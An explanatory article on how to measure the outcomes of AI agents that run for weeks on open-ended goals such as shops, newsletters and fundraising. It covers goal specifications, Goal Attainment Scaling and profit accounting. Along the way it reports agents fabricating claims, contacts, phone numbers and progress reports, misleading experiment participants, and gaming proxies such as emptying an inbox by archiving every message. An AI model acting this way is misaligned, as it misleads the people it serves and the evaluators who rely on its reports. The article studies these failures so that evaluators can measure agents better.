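# Outcome measures for AI agents pursuing open-ended goals over weeks

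## What a long open-ended run is and what can be measured in it

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, so that the text it produces can trigger actions in the world. Most tests of agents last minutes or hours and have a known answer. Since 2025 a few companies and research groups have also given agents broad goals, such as running a shop or raising money for charity, and let them work for days, weeks or months with real customers on the live internet. These goals are open-ended, meaning that they have no fixed end state and no single correct result. A run is one continuous deployment of an agent, or a team of agents, on one goal. An outcome measure is a number, computed by a stated rule, that shows how far a run achieved its purpose.

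Long open-ended runs produce many numbers, such as counts of dollars, subscribers, emails and hours. Most of these mean little without knowing what happened during the run and what someone wanted to learn from it.

### Inside a run

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. To keep an agent running for weeks, a surrounding program, called the scaffold, has to repeatedly supply the right text. The AI Village, launched in 2025 by the research initiative AI Digest, is a convenient example because its chat logs and the agents' memories are public.

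Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, describes the cycle in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. At the start of a session, the agent receives a prompt with its identity, a description of the Village, its tools, the current goal, recent chat messages, its memory file and a little of its history on the computer. The model then repeatedly writes out some reasoning and takes one action, such as a click, a scroll or a message to the group. After 40 actions, the agent has to consolidate by writing whatever it will need later in the memory file. When that file grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. The next session's prompt includes the updated file.

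When an agent's summaries are repeatedly compressed, a line such as "that issue has been resolved" can remain after the doubt or the check behind it has been dropped. An error from the first week can therefore affect the agent's work in the third. This matters for measurement because the agent's own account of its progress is a summary of those summaries and can repeat their errors.

The AI Village ran more agents for longer each day as it went on. Its team reports in a review of 2025 that it set 16 goals for 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek between April and December. Each agent had its own Linux computer, full internet access, a Google workspace and a place in a shared group chat. A new goal came every one to four weeks, and the agents spent between 20 and 80 hours on each. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that four agents worked about two hours a day for 30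 days in the first run, which is about 60 hours of running time. The team replaced weaker models with newer ones along the way, so only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was there from beginning to end. By December eleven agents were working four hours a day, and Kozobarich later found 27 agents working eight hours a day.

Human involvement also changed. At first, any visitor could talk to the agents in the chat. The team closed the chat to visitors midway through a contest in which the agents ran merchandise shops. After that, it stepped in mainly to set goals and to help when agents seemed to give up or met technical obstacles they could not get past. It also intervened when agents were misleading an experiment's participants about payment and ethics approval. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such experiments, lists the human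 role in the Village as "setup-only". The team's own account does not support that label, which overstates the agents' independence.

The results of the 16 goals have no common unit. The agents brought 23 people to a park for a live event, recruited 39 participants for an experiment of their own design, built a web tool that screens people for poverty benefits, and played a chess tournament. One agent's blog gained 98 subscribers in a week.

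Other runs stay closer to ordinary business:

- Project Vend was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which Anthropic had an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run with a web search tool and an email tool for requesting restocking and contacting wholesalers.
- Andon Market is a San Francisco shop for which the start-up Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, then handed an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and the management of two employees, as Observer describes.
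- The Andon Café in Stockholm has an agent named Mona in charge of nearly everything except making and serving the coffee, in the account of Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).
- Bottleneck Labs, a research group, told seven models to earn money within 72 hours and gave each $300, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026), which relays a report by the German site Golem.de.

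### How a run differs from a benchmark task

A benchmark tests many models on the same fixed set of tasks. Each task has a definite end and a checker, usually a program, that decides whether the agent succeeded. The tasks are practical to repeat, so the tester can report an average and a spread. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, extends this form to long workflows. It rebuilds workflows from real computer use as reproducible environments and scores the final state of the machine. It also warns that strong agents can sometimes exploit vague scoring criteria to earn credit without completing the intended work.

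Nobody can write a checker for an open-ended goal such as "reduce global poverty", and a run on such a goal ends only when the time or money runs out or the experimenter decides to stop. Repeating a run is also expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on one run in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and took it through Apple's review, and they cite a run at Anthropic, in which agents wrote a C compiler, that cost about $20,000. Most published results are therefore based on a single run.

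Kapoor and colleagues call such tests open-world evaluations and characterize them by five features: whether the setting is live, how long and complex the task is, how few tasks there are, whether humans may help with obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, and whether evaluators judge the result mainly by reading the logs. No single feature is decisive, and they include a project in which Claude played a Pokémon game for weeks, although it took place in a sandbox rather than a live setting.

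Kapoor and colleagues argue for accepting the messiness of open-ended runs because benchmark scores can err in both directions. A score can be too low because a CAPTCHA (a test to keep bots out) or a rate limit stopped an agent that could otherwise have done the job, or too high because developers trained models on very similar tasks. But open-ended runs have considerable drawbacks. Websites change between runs, two groups with nominally similar set-ups can get results that aren't comparable, and results can vary more from one run to the next than between two models. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that these runs are good for finding out what an agent can do but poor for ranking agents. That seems right, and it is a reason to be wary of rankings based on one run per model.

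### Construct, proxy, ground truth and exposure

A construct is the thing one wants to know about, and a proxy is something countable that stands in for it. When the Village agents designed an experiment and recruited 39 people, the construct was presumably the ability to carry out research with human participants, and the number recruited was a proxy for it. That number is a fair sign that agents can reach people and get them to take part. But the experiment had no control condition, so it could not show its treatment's effect, and the count would have been the same without that flaw.

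People who disagree about a result often disagree about what it was meant to measure. For example, a C compiler written by AI agents passed 99% of a standard set of stress tests and compiled the Linux kernel, but it produced less efficient code than an established compiler does with its optimisations switched off. Enthusiasts and critics both had these facts right, but enthusiasts compared the compiler with what agents could do before, while critics compared it with what a competent engineer would deliver. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that experimenters state which capability they are measuring and what success would imply.

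Kozobarich observes that agents also have no scoreboard to consult, so they decide for themselves what counts as finished, and often get it wrong. When the Village agents were offered a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks, they took five minutes to turn an idea for a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors, an analytics dashboard and a fallback procedure for email. The project became too complicated to carry out, so pages of planning would have been a very poor measure of progress that day.

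Ground truth is an independent fact used to check a score. When Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests but had done only a fraction of them, the ground truth was the number of finished tests in the record. Independence is important because agents can agree on something false. In another run, o3 referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist, and every other agent came to accept it, so a poll of the agents would have confirmed the list. A bank statement provides good ground truth for sales, but some constructs, such as the health of a community, may have no ground truth, only better and worse proxies.

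Exposure is the amount of running, in hours, actions or transactions, by which one divides a count of events:

rate = number of events ÷ exposure

Raw error counts from the Village can mislead because the agents' total running time changed. It rose from 8 agent-hours a day in April (four agents for two hours each) to 44 in December (eleven agents for four hours each). Even if the agents' hourly error rate had stayed the same, they would have made five and a half times as many errors per day in December as in April.

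Evaluators must also choose a unit of exposure, such as actions or hours. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly double the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Village. If each made one error in every hundred actions, they would have the same error rate per action, but Opus 4.5 would make nearly twice as many errors per hour. An employer who pays for finished work will care about errors per action, while someone who has to watch the agent will care about errors per hour.

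### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure, because a proxy tracks its construct only as long as people or machines improve the proxy in the usual way. An empty inbox, for example, normally means that somebody has dealt with the mail. Gemini 3 Pro, pursuing the goal of an empty inbox in the Village, archived every message at once. The inbox was then empty, but this no longer showed that anyone had dealt with the mail.

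Benchmarks suffer from this mostly during training, before the test begins. Kapoor and colleagues write that any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is precise enough to optimise for. In an open-ended evaluation, the pressure also acts during the run, because the instruction often names the proxy. An agent told to win the most subscribers has the evaluator's measure as its goal from the start, and has weeks to find easy ways to raise it. Detecting such gaming requires checking the records, but the law is already a reason to compute more than one measure, including some that the instruction does not mention.

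### Results, reliability and side effects

Result measures cover how much of the goal the agent achieved, reliability measures cover how steadily it worked and how much help it needed, and side-effect measures cover what the run did to people and things outside the goal. The iPhone app illustrates all three. The result was that Apple published the app. Reliability was imperfect, since humans stepped in five times, once because the agent had lost track of credentials it already had. The side effect was that the agent invented a phone number when filling in an official form. A report of the result alone would have omitted this, and Apple's reviewers did not catch it.

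The table lists the main candidates and uses three terms that need defining. The cost boundary is the rule for which costs (such as goods, rent, wages, model usage and staff time) count against the agent. A serious failure is an event that meets a severity threshold written down before the run. A commitment is a statement by the agent, made to an identifiable party or adopted as its own rule, that it will do a specific thing by a stated or implied time.

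| Measure | Kind | What it counts | Divided by | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | Result | Conditions met, from a list fixed before the run | Conditions on the list | How much of the task did the agent finish? |
| Profit or loss | Result | Revenue minus all costs inside the cost boundary | Weeks of trading, or starting capital | Did the business earn more than it used up? |
| Money raised | Result | Donations received, minus those that would have come without the agent | Cost of the run | Was the fundraising worth its cost? |
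| Community building | Result | People who come back or take part | People who joined | Did a lasting group form? |
| Time to first serious failure | Reliability | Running time before the first serious failure | Nothing; one value per run | How long does the agent work before something goes badly wrong? |
| Serious failure rate | Reliability | Serious failures | Hours, actions or transactions | How often do things go badly wrong? |
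| Human interventions | Reliability | Human acts that change what the agent does or repair what it did | Running hours | How much supervision does the agent need? |
| Commitments kept | Reliability | Commitments met on time | Commitments that fell due | Can other people rely on the agent's word? |
| Error recovery | Reliability | Errors after which the agent returned to correct operation without help | All errors found | Does the agent put its own mistakes right? |
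| Harm to outsiders | Side effect | Unwanted messages, false claims, losses to third parties | Messages delivered, or people contacted | What did the run cost people who had no part in it? |

Much of the difficulty is in filling in the fourth column. An agent that keeps 80 of 100 commitments has kept far more than one that keeps 9 of 10, but the second agent is safer to deal with because it keeps a larger share. The right base can also differ between two questions about the same event. During two outreach campaigns, Claude agents in the Village tried to send about 300 emails, most of them with fabricated claims about partnerships or about how many people had taken up a game. Only a few dozen arrived, because the rest went to addresses that did not exist. The delivered emails are the right base for measuring harm to recipients, while all of the roughly 300 attempted emails are the right base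 for measuring how often the agents made things up.

### What a number adds to an existence proof

The Village team calls its results "existence proofs of agent behavior, not controlled measurements". They show that a behavior can occur, but another run might have gone quite differently. The team gives four reasons for this caution.

First, each model had only one instance with one accumulated memory, so nobody can separate the model's character from that instance's history. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a series of interface errors in its memory and then mistook its next misclick for another system fault; a fresh copy might never have developed the habit. Second, the scaffold was general-purpose, and the same model might have done better with a tool built for a particular job. Third, the agents got in one another's way. In the few trials where the team gave a Village goal to a single agent, it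 typically did about as well as the whole group. Fourth, the agents had to work by mouse and screen, which was a weak point, especially for the early models. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place.

Reporting a number does not solve these problems, but it makes an existence proof more specific. "An agent can attract readers" could mean three readers or a million. A count of 98 subscribers in a week shows that one agent reached that level at least once, under known conditions, though it is little guide to what a typical attempt would yield.

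Numbers are more informative about events that recur within a run, since a single run contains thousands of actions. The team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' written reasoning for signs of deliberate deception and found 64 cases, about 6 in 10,000, in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so. This rate is a lower bound for fabrication in general, because the team also saw agents make false and self-serving claims without stating any such intention in their reasoning. Researchers could still compare it with next year's rate if the search stays the same.

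But the thousands of actions in a run are not independent trials. The four agents in the Village at the time each lost more than eight hours to the imaginary contact list, or over 32 agent-hours in total. Counting by agent gives four failures, but all four had the same cause, and a second run in which o3 never mentioned a list might have had no failures.

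## Stating the goal so that its completion can be scored

A goal like "Build an audience for this newsletter" can't be scored as written, because "audience" could mean a long mailing list, fifty people who read every issue, or a burst of visits to the website. An evaluator who chooses among these after the run will be tempted to pick whichever number came out best. The remedy is an outcome specification, a short document that fixes, before the run, what the evaluator will count and how.

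Few published runs have a complete goal statement. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every open-world evaluation they surveyed lacked a clearly defined construct, a record of human interventions, public logs, or a report of cost alongside capability.

### Writing the specification

The construct has to be defined before the measure is chosen, because it determines what is worth counting. If the newsletter's publisher wants long-term readers, sign-ups are a better proxy than page views, and sign-ups that last are better still. A publisher who wanted to reach fifty particular policymakers might give the agent the same instruction but would need a different count.

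Here is a possible specification for a four-week run, with invented figures.

| Element | Entry for the newsletter |
|---|---|
| Construct | Ability to find people who want to keep reading |
| Countable result | A new subscriber who signed up personally, confirmed the address by clicking a link, and still subscribes on day 42 |
| Data source | The newsletter service's own subscriber list, which the evaluator downloads, with the date and origin of each sign-up |
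| Time window | Sign-ups from day 1 to day 28, counted on day 42 |
| Exposure | 112 agent-hours (one agent, four hours a day, 28 days) |
| Cost boundary | Model usage, advertising and newsletter fees up to day 42; set-up and staff time listed separately |
| What voids the result | Paid or fake sign-ups arranged by the agent, or false claims in its messages to the public |
| Primary measure | Number of lasting new subscribers |

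The data source should be a record that the agent does not write, since agents sometimes inflate their own results. It should also show how people found the agent's work. The AI Village team notes that the agents' audience often consisted of people already watching the project. Some of the 98 subscribers to the Village's most popular blog may therefore have subscribed more because they already followed the project than because of the agent's skill, and the total alone doesn't show how many.

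The time window needs a date for counting the result as well as dates for the work. The agent that built an iPhone app for Kapoor and colleagues took about 45 minutes to write and submit it, and Apple's decision came ten days later. An evaluator who counted the result after a week would have recorded a failure. For the newsletter, the extra two weeks before the count give people who signed up on impulse time to unsubscribe.

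To measure exposure, the evaluator should record the number of issues published and invitations sent as well as the agent-hours, because an agent can gain subscribers through good writing or by inviting many strangers.

The reported cost of a task depends heavily on which expenses are counted. Developing and submitting the iPhone app cost $25 in model usage, and checking on Apple's review for ten days cost about $975 more. Preparing the accounts and computer had already taken $50 and roughly eight hours of staff time. The app's cost could therefore be reported as $25, about $1,000, or about $1,050 plus a day of staff time. An estimate based on the early days would have been too high, because the agent later found a cheaper way to check the review and cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

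Some rules should act as gates, meaning that an agent that breaks one has its score voided or capped, however good its other numbers are. In the Village's chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a powerful chess program, instead of choosing their own moves. Those wins count if the tournament is meant to measure the ability to win by any available means, but not if it is meant to measure skill at chess. The evaluator should decide this in advance, because afterwards they will know which agent benefits. Minor contamination calls for a milder rule. If a stranger's bot adds a few fake addresses to the newsletter's list, the evaluator can remove them.

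The goal should also include a rule about help from other agents. When the Village agents competed at computer games, they announced which games they were beating, and others chose the same games and got higher totals than they would have alone. In repeat experiments without the shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it picked.

Finally, the evaluator names one primary measure. If ten unrelated measures each have a 10% chance of looking impressive by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. For the iPhone app, the primary measure was whether Apple published it. The number of human interventions was a secondary measure, and unavoidable interventions were counted separately from those caused by the agent's limitations.

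Deciding how much of this to tell the agent is harder. The agent needs to know the goal and the prohibitions, but telling it about a secondary measure can distort its behavior. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. They suspect that this encouraged it to invent a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one.

They also recommend a dry run of the evaluation criteria as well as the software. For the newsletter, the evaluator could sign up a few test addresses, cancel one, and check that the downloaded list shows both the sign-ups and the cancellation. Otherwise, the evaluator might not learn until day 42 that the service deletes the records of people who leave.

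### Four ways to score completion

Suppose the publisher hoped for 200 lasting new subscribers and the run ends with 130. The table shows four ways to score this result. The milestones are a sign-up page, a first issue, four issues, and then 25, 100 and 200 lasting subscribers.

| Method | Calculation | Score | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 130 is below 200 | Fail | A near miss looks like no progress |
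| Share of milestones | 5 of 6 reached | 83% | Easy steps raise the score |
| Distance to target | 130 ÷ 200 | 65% | A different target gives a different score |
| Graded attainment | 130 is in the band "better than expected" | +1 | Low expectations raise the score |

Pass-or-fail scoring works best when an outside event marks completion, as when Apple published the app. Even then, a pass can hide defects, such as the published app's nonworking sound switch and the visible formatting errors in its App Store screenshot. A newsletter has no natural end point, so the result depends on the publisher's chosen target of 200 readers, and a single reader can make the difference between success and failure.

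A single pass also leaves open how often the agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting successes per dollar, or pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Someone looking for early signs of a capability may care about the 67%, but a publisher who intends to run the agent once should care about the 20%.

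Milestones give credit for unfinished work. *OSWorld 2.0* uses them because pass-or-fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that does nothing useful and one that misses only the final check. Its 108 tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. An agent can complete the steps in any order without losing credit. Programs do most of the checking, and language models judge the parts that need interpretation, which make up about 12% of the total score.

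The choice of score makes a big difference to the results, which date from June 2026. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the partial credit. The choice can also change how systems rank. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but finished fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). On tasks that would take a person more than 163 minutes, none of the models plotted finished anything, although their partial scores stayed high. Someone who read only those partial scores might wrongly expect a useful fraction of finished work from a long assignment.

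*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra computation mostly increases partial credit rather than completion. Its comparison of GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 is weak evidence for this. Opus 4.8 produced about six times as much text and scored 5.3 points higher on partial credit, but it scored 7.6 points higher on completion. The two models also differ in other ways, so the amount of computation may not explain either difference.

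Evaluators need to check whether milestones are too lenient or too strict. One *OSWorld 2.0* task asks for the shortest walking route. If the checker looks only at the places along the route, an agent can earn credit for a driving route. A checker can also reject a correct answer because of harmless formatting. To find such mistakes, the benchmark's developers had two people complete every task and then ran several strong agents on it. A one-off run rarely gets that much preparation, but an evaluator can at least score a few hypothetical outcomes by hand. In the newsletter example, an agent that published four issues that nobody read would reach the first three of the six milestones and score 50%. Those three milestones measure activity, and removing them would reduce the score to zero.

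Distance to a target avoids arbitrary steps and uses the full count:

score = (final count − starting count) ÷ (target − starting count)

However, the score means little if the target is arbitrary. The same 130 new subscribers are 65% of a target of 200, 130% of 100 and 13% of 1,000. A sensible target could be based on the newsletter's growth before the run, or on what a person achieved in the same number of hours. Without such a basis, the raw count is more informative than the percentage. The formula also counts every subscriber as equal progress, although the first fifty may be friends of the publisher and the next fifty strangers, who are usually harder to recruit.

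None of these methods alone accounts for an agent that abandons its goal. GPT-5 and o3 neglected goals in the Village to work on spreadsheets for weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro published a plea for help after its own misclicks convinced it that it was trapped. An agent that gives up keeps the milestones it has already reached, and its subscriber count may keep rising. The evaluator should therefore report the share of agent-hours spent on the assigned goal, and should keep abandoned runs in any average, because leaving them out would show only how well agents do when they persist.

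Agents can also redefine a goal, for example by deciding that "audience" means page views and then reporting success, but the score should still follow the written specification. If an agent has a good reason to change course, such as the newsletter service closing down, the evaluator can record the change and describe the later work separately, without changing the score for the original goal.

### Goal Attainment Scaling

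Graded attainment levels come from a clinic that had trouble comparing very different goals. Kiresuk and Sherman's *Goal Attainment Scaling* (1968) described a method for evaluating a community mental health centre in Minneapolis. Its patients were aged 16 to 80, and a single questionnaire would have scored many of them on problems they did not have. Therapists complained about being judged by a standard personality test, the Minnesota Multiphasic: "I'm not trying to cure his Multiphasic!" An elderly patient might simply need a way to visit friends after his bus service ended. The Village's goals are similarly hard to compare.

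In the 1968 procedure, a person or committee chooses a patient's goals before treatment and describes several possible outcomes for each one. The most likely outcome scores 0, the least favorable −2 and the most favorable +2. The committee may also weight each goal by importance. The patient is then randomly assigned to a treatment. After a fixed period, such as a year, someone who had no part in the treatment determines which outcome the patient has reached for each goal.

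Kiresuk and Sherman preferred that the therapist not know the chosen goals, so that he would not work only on those. An agent has to know its main goal, but evaluators can withhold the scoring levels.

*Goal Attainment Scaling in rehabilitation* (Krasny-Pacini, Hiebel and colleagues, 2013) collects the rules for writing good levels. Each scale should track only one kind of change. The levels should describe things an outsider can observe, and there should be no gaps or overlaps between them. The steps from one level to the next should be about equally difficult, and even the top level, +2, should be realistic. Writing all five levels takes 10 to 45 minutes by the estimates the paper cites, which is short compared with a run of several weeks.

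Here are three scales for the newsletter, again with invented levels. Each band is twice the size of the one before, on the assumption that doubling an audience is about equally hard at each stage.

| Sub-goal | Weight | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting new subscribers | 3 | 0–24 | 25–49 | 50–99 | 100–199 | 200 or more | 130, so +1 |
| New subscribers who click a link or reply | 2 | Under 5% | 5% to under 10% | 10% to under 20% | 20% to under 40% | 40% or more | 14%, so 0 |
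| Other newsletters that recommend it | 1 | None | 1 | 2–3 | 4–7 | 8 or more | 1, so −1 |

Kiresuk and Sherman combine the levels into a single number called T:

T = 50 + 10·Σ(w·x) / √((1−ρ)·Σw² + ρ·(Σw)²)

Here w is a sub-goal's weight, x is the level reached, and ρ (rho) is the expected average correlation between the scales. Evaluators usually set ρ at 0.3, which assumes that success on one sub-goal is modestly correlated with success on the others.

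The formula assumes that each x has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 over many cases. The weighted sum Σ(w·x) then averages 0. Its variance is the sum of the squared weights, plus ρ times the product of the two weights for every ordered pair of different scales. This simplifies to the expression under the root. Dividing by the root gives the sum a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying by 10 and adding 50 gives T an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

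For the newsletter, the calculation is:

- Σ(w·x) = 3×1 + 2×0 + 1×(−1) = 2
- Σw² = 9 + 4 + 1 = 14
- (Σw)² = 6² = 36
- √(0.7×14 + 0.3×36) = √20.6 ≈ 4.54
- T = 50 + 20/4.54 ≈ 54.4

Overall, the agent did better than expected by a little under half a standard deviation. The choice of ρ hardly changes the score here. T would be 55.3 with ρ at 0, and 54.1 with ρ at 0.44, the value that one study of cognitive rehabilitation found.

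The weights matter more. With equal weights the levels cancel out and T is 50, and with the weights reversed it is 45.6. Turner-Stokes, in *Goal Attainment Scaling (GAS) in Rehabilitation*, a practical guide for clinicians, reports that weighted and unweighted scores are very closely correlated across patients and considers equal weights adequate. The choice of weights may therefore matter little across a large group, but in a single run it can determine whether the agent appears to have beaten expectations. Equal weights are the safer default, and any others should be in the specification before the run starts.

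Krasny-Pacini and colleagues advise placing the starting position at −2, so that −1 can record progress that falls short of the goal. But this leaves no lower score for deterioration. An agent that drove away half of the newsletter's existing readers and attracted nobody would score −2 for subscribers, the same as an agent that did nothing. A separate count of lost readers would distinguish the two.

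### Objections to attainment scores

Whoever sets the levels can cheat by setting them too low. A company that wants to advertise its agent could define 20 subscribers as the expected result and then report that the agent did far better than expected. Kiresuk and Sherman replied that their method lets anyone inspect the goals, and that if the goals are too easy, nearly everyone will reach them, which exposes the problem. Randomly assigning patients to therapists also helps, because whoever sets the levels does not know which therapist would benefit from low ones. Evaluators can do the same for agents by writing the levels before deciding which model gets the goal.

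Turner-Stokes adds a numerical check. If a team's expectations are unbiased, its T-scores should average about 50 over many patients, while overcautious goals will raise the average. This check is of little use for a single agent run. Even over many runs, an average of 65 could mean either that the levels were too easy or that a new model was much better than anyone expected.

Scores also depend on who writes the levels. Seaberg and Gillespie's critique of the method, *Goal Attainment Scaling* (1976), cites a comparison in which clients scored much higher on goals they had prepared themselves than on goals prepared by clinicians. The comparison could not establish whether the clients had chosen easier goals or more relevant ones. If an agent drafts its own levels, its scores are open to the same doubt, so someone else should write them.

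Seaberg and Gillespie also argue that the method measures how accurately someone predicted an outcome rather than progress. Turner-Stokes largely accepts this. She says a score depends on both the patient's ability to reach the goal and the clinician's ability to predict the result, and she compares the method to measuring with a piece of elastic. She therefore recommends using it alongside standard measures. I think the objection is especially serious for AI agents, because expectations change with every new generation of models. If an evaluator raises the levels for each new model, T could stay at 50 for years while the subscriber counts grow tenfold.

 

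Critics also object to the arithmetic. The levels are ordinal, which means they are ranked but not necessarily evenly spaced. Yet the formula treats going from one recommending newsletter to two as the same size of step as going from 49 subscribers to 50, or from 25 to 99. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues describe a simulation by Tennant of 300 people with ten scales each. He compared ordinary T-scores with scores from values converted to a true interval scale, and the two differed by more than 10 points, enough to matter clinically, in 14.7% of cases.

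Turner-Stokes defends T-scores by arguing that unbiased goals will produce a normal distribution over a large enough group, so the scores behave like interval measurements. Malec also defends them, having found that they correlated similarly with other rehabilitation scales whether he used the raw values or only their ranks. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues find neither point sufficient, because the formula does not guarantee a normal distribution and similar correlations do not make T a valid measure. They recommend medians and rank tests instead. The newsletter's median level is 0, or "as expected", but with only three scales, publishing all three levels is just as easy.

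T-scores from different goals are also hard to compare, because they are measured against different expectations. A T of 54 for a newsletter and 60 for a charity campaign would not show that an agent is better at fundraising than at finding readers. Kiresuk and Sherman urged caution in comparing programs that set their scales differently. The number of scales also affects the score. With equal weights, an agent that reaches +1 on its only scale gets a T of 60, while one that reaches +1 on all three of its scales gets 63.7. Random assignment protects comparisons between treatments within one program, and the equivalent for agents is to give every model the same sub-goals, levels and weights.

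## Profit and loss

People use the word "profit" for several different figures. The bank balance looks like the easiest to measure because the bank keeps the record, but it doesn't always show whether a business is making money. The balance falls when a shop stocks its shelves, though the owner may be no poorer. It can also rise every month while the shop costs more to run than it earns, if someone else pays the rent.

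### Four measures of profit

| Measure | Formula | Choices it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Change in cash | Closing balance − opening balance − money the owner added | Whether customers or suppliers still have to pay or deliver |
| Change in net worth | Change in (cash + uncollected takings + stock − debts) − money the owner added | What the unsold stock is worth |
| Operating profit | Revenue after refunds − cost of the goods sold − running costs the business pays | When a sale counts, and how to spread start-up costs |
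| Full-cost profit | Operating profit − costs that others pay, such as model usage, rent, wages and staff help | Which costs to include, and the price of an hour of unpaid help |

Suppose an agent starts a market stall with $1,000. In the first month it buys 200 mugs at $4 each, sells 50 of them at $10 each, refunds $20 and pays $100 for the stall. Its sponsor pays $150 for model usage and spends five hours, worth $30 each, delivering mugs.

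- Change in cash: 500 − 20 − 800 − 100 = −$420
- Change in net worth: −420 + (150 unsold mugs × $4) = +$180
- Operating profit: 480 − (50 × 4) − 100 = +$180
- Full-cost profit: 180 − 150 − 150 = −$120

Net worth and operating profit agree here because both count an unsold mug at the $4 the agent paid for it. If nobody wants the remaining mugs, both fall to −$420.

Evaluators face a similar choice with start-up costs. Before Andon Market opened, Luna found painters through Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. If the painting cost $3,600, an evaluator could charge all of it to the first month or $100 to each month of the three-year lease. Spreading the cost is fairer when the run is short, but it assumes the shop will last three years.

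### Stock, refunds and advance payments

In the first phase of Project Vend, which lasted about a month in 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a shop with instructions to make a profit. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Andon Labs charged it an hourly fee for physical work such as restocking, so its costs included some of the human help. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) charts the shop's "net value" and concludes that it did not succeed at making money. Stock purchases were part of the problem, and the steepest drop in net value came when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes that it was going to sell for less than it had paid.

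The size and timing of such a drop depend on how the evaluator values the cubes. The loss appears only as they sell if they are valued at their purchase price, but immediately if they are valued at the price they will sell for. Accountants normally use the lower of the two, which is a sensible rule for agents too because it keeps a bad purchase from inflating an agent's measured wealth.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) scores a simulated vending-machine business by its net worth, which includes unsold products at their wholesale price. Each of the ten runs by the two best models began with $500. Only one ended with more than $500 in cash, and it was not the run with the highest net worth. In the run with the highest net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products instead of using what it already had in storage, and the unused stock counted toward its score. The benchmark's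 successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, counts only the bank balance at the end of a simulated year. This removes the reward for hoarding but gives an agent a reason to let its shelves run empty in the last weeks.

Refunds complicated the second phase of Project Vend. Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, gave it better research and stock-keeping tools, and added a second agent as its chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London. This time Anthropic reported the weekly profit margin (profit divided by revenue) and found that weeks with a negative margin had largely disappeared.

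After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but the chief executive also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. An evaluator who measured only discounts and giveaways would have concluded that the agents had learned discipline. A refund can come weeks after the sale, so the margin for a given week depends on which date the evaluator uses. A store credit is a debt that a cash measure leaves out until the customer spends it.

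The agents' own figures were not reliable enough to replace the payment records. In one message, the chief executive gave a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, but the gap was actually $12,350.80.

Advance payments can make a new business look better than it is. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), published in mid-May, reports that the Stockholm café had revenue of 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in two weeks. Two unusual deals account for 27% of it. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes that people could exchange for coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café still had to make the 300 coffees, and only about $49 of the pastry money belongs to the first two weeks.

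In the same month, Daily Sabah described the café as struggling. The café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained. Both accounts can be accurate, since one concerns sales and the other cash. The shrinking budget also doesn't establish the size of the loss. Mona's early task list included a $13,000 deposit, and if that came out of the budget and is refundable, it reduced the café's cash but not its net worth.

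### Where to draw the cost boundary

Andon Labs rents the premises of Andon Market for $7,500 a month. It formally employs the store's workers, with guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026), and pays for the Claude model that runs Luna. So the $100,000 that Luna received does not have to cover all the store's costs.

In the store's first weeks, journalists gave conflicting accounts of its finances. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reported a loss of around $13,000, while Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reported that Luna had spent about $13,000. *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) quoted the co-founder Axel Backlund as saying that Luna "is making a profit".

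Figures from the founders, reported by the aggregator Particle News, probably explain the confusion. Luna had spent roughly $15,000 on stock and sold about $2,000 worth, a difference of $13,000. The reported loss would then be this drop in cash, which counts the unsold stock as worthless and leaves out the rent. Backlund may have meant only that the goods sold for more than they cost. For example, if Luna charged twice the wholesale price, the $2,000 in sales would have included $1,000 of profit before other expenses.

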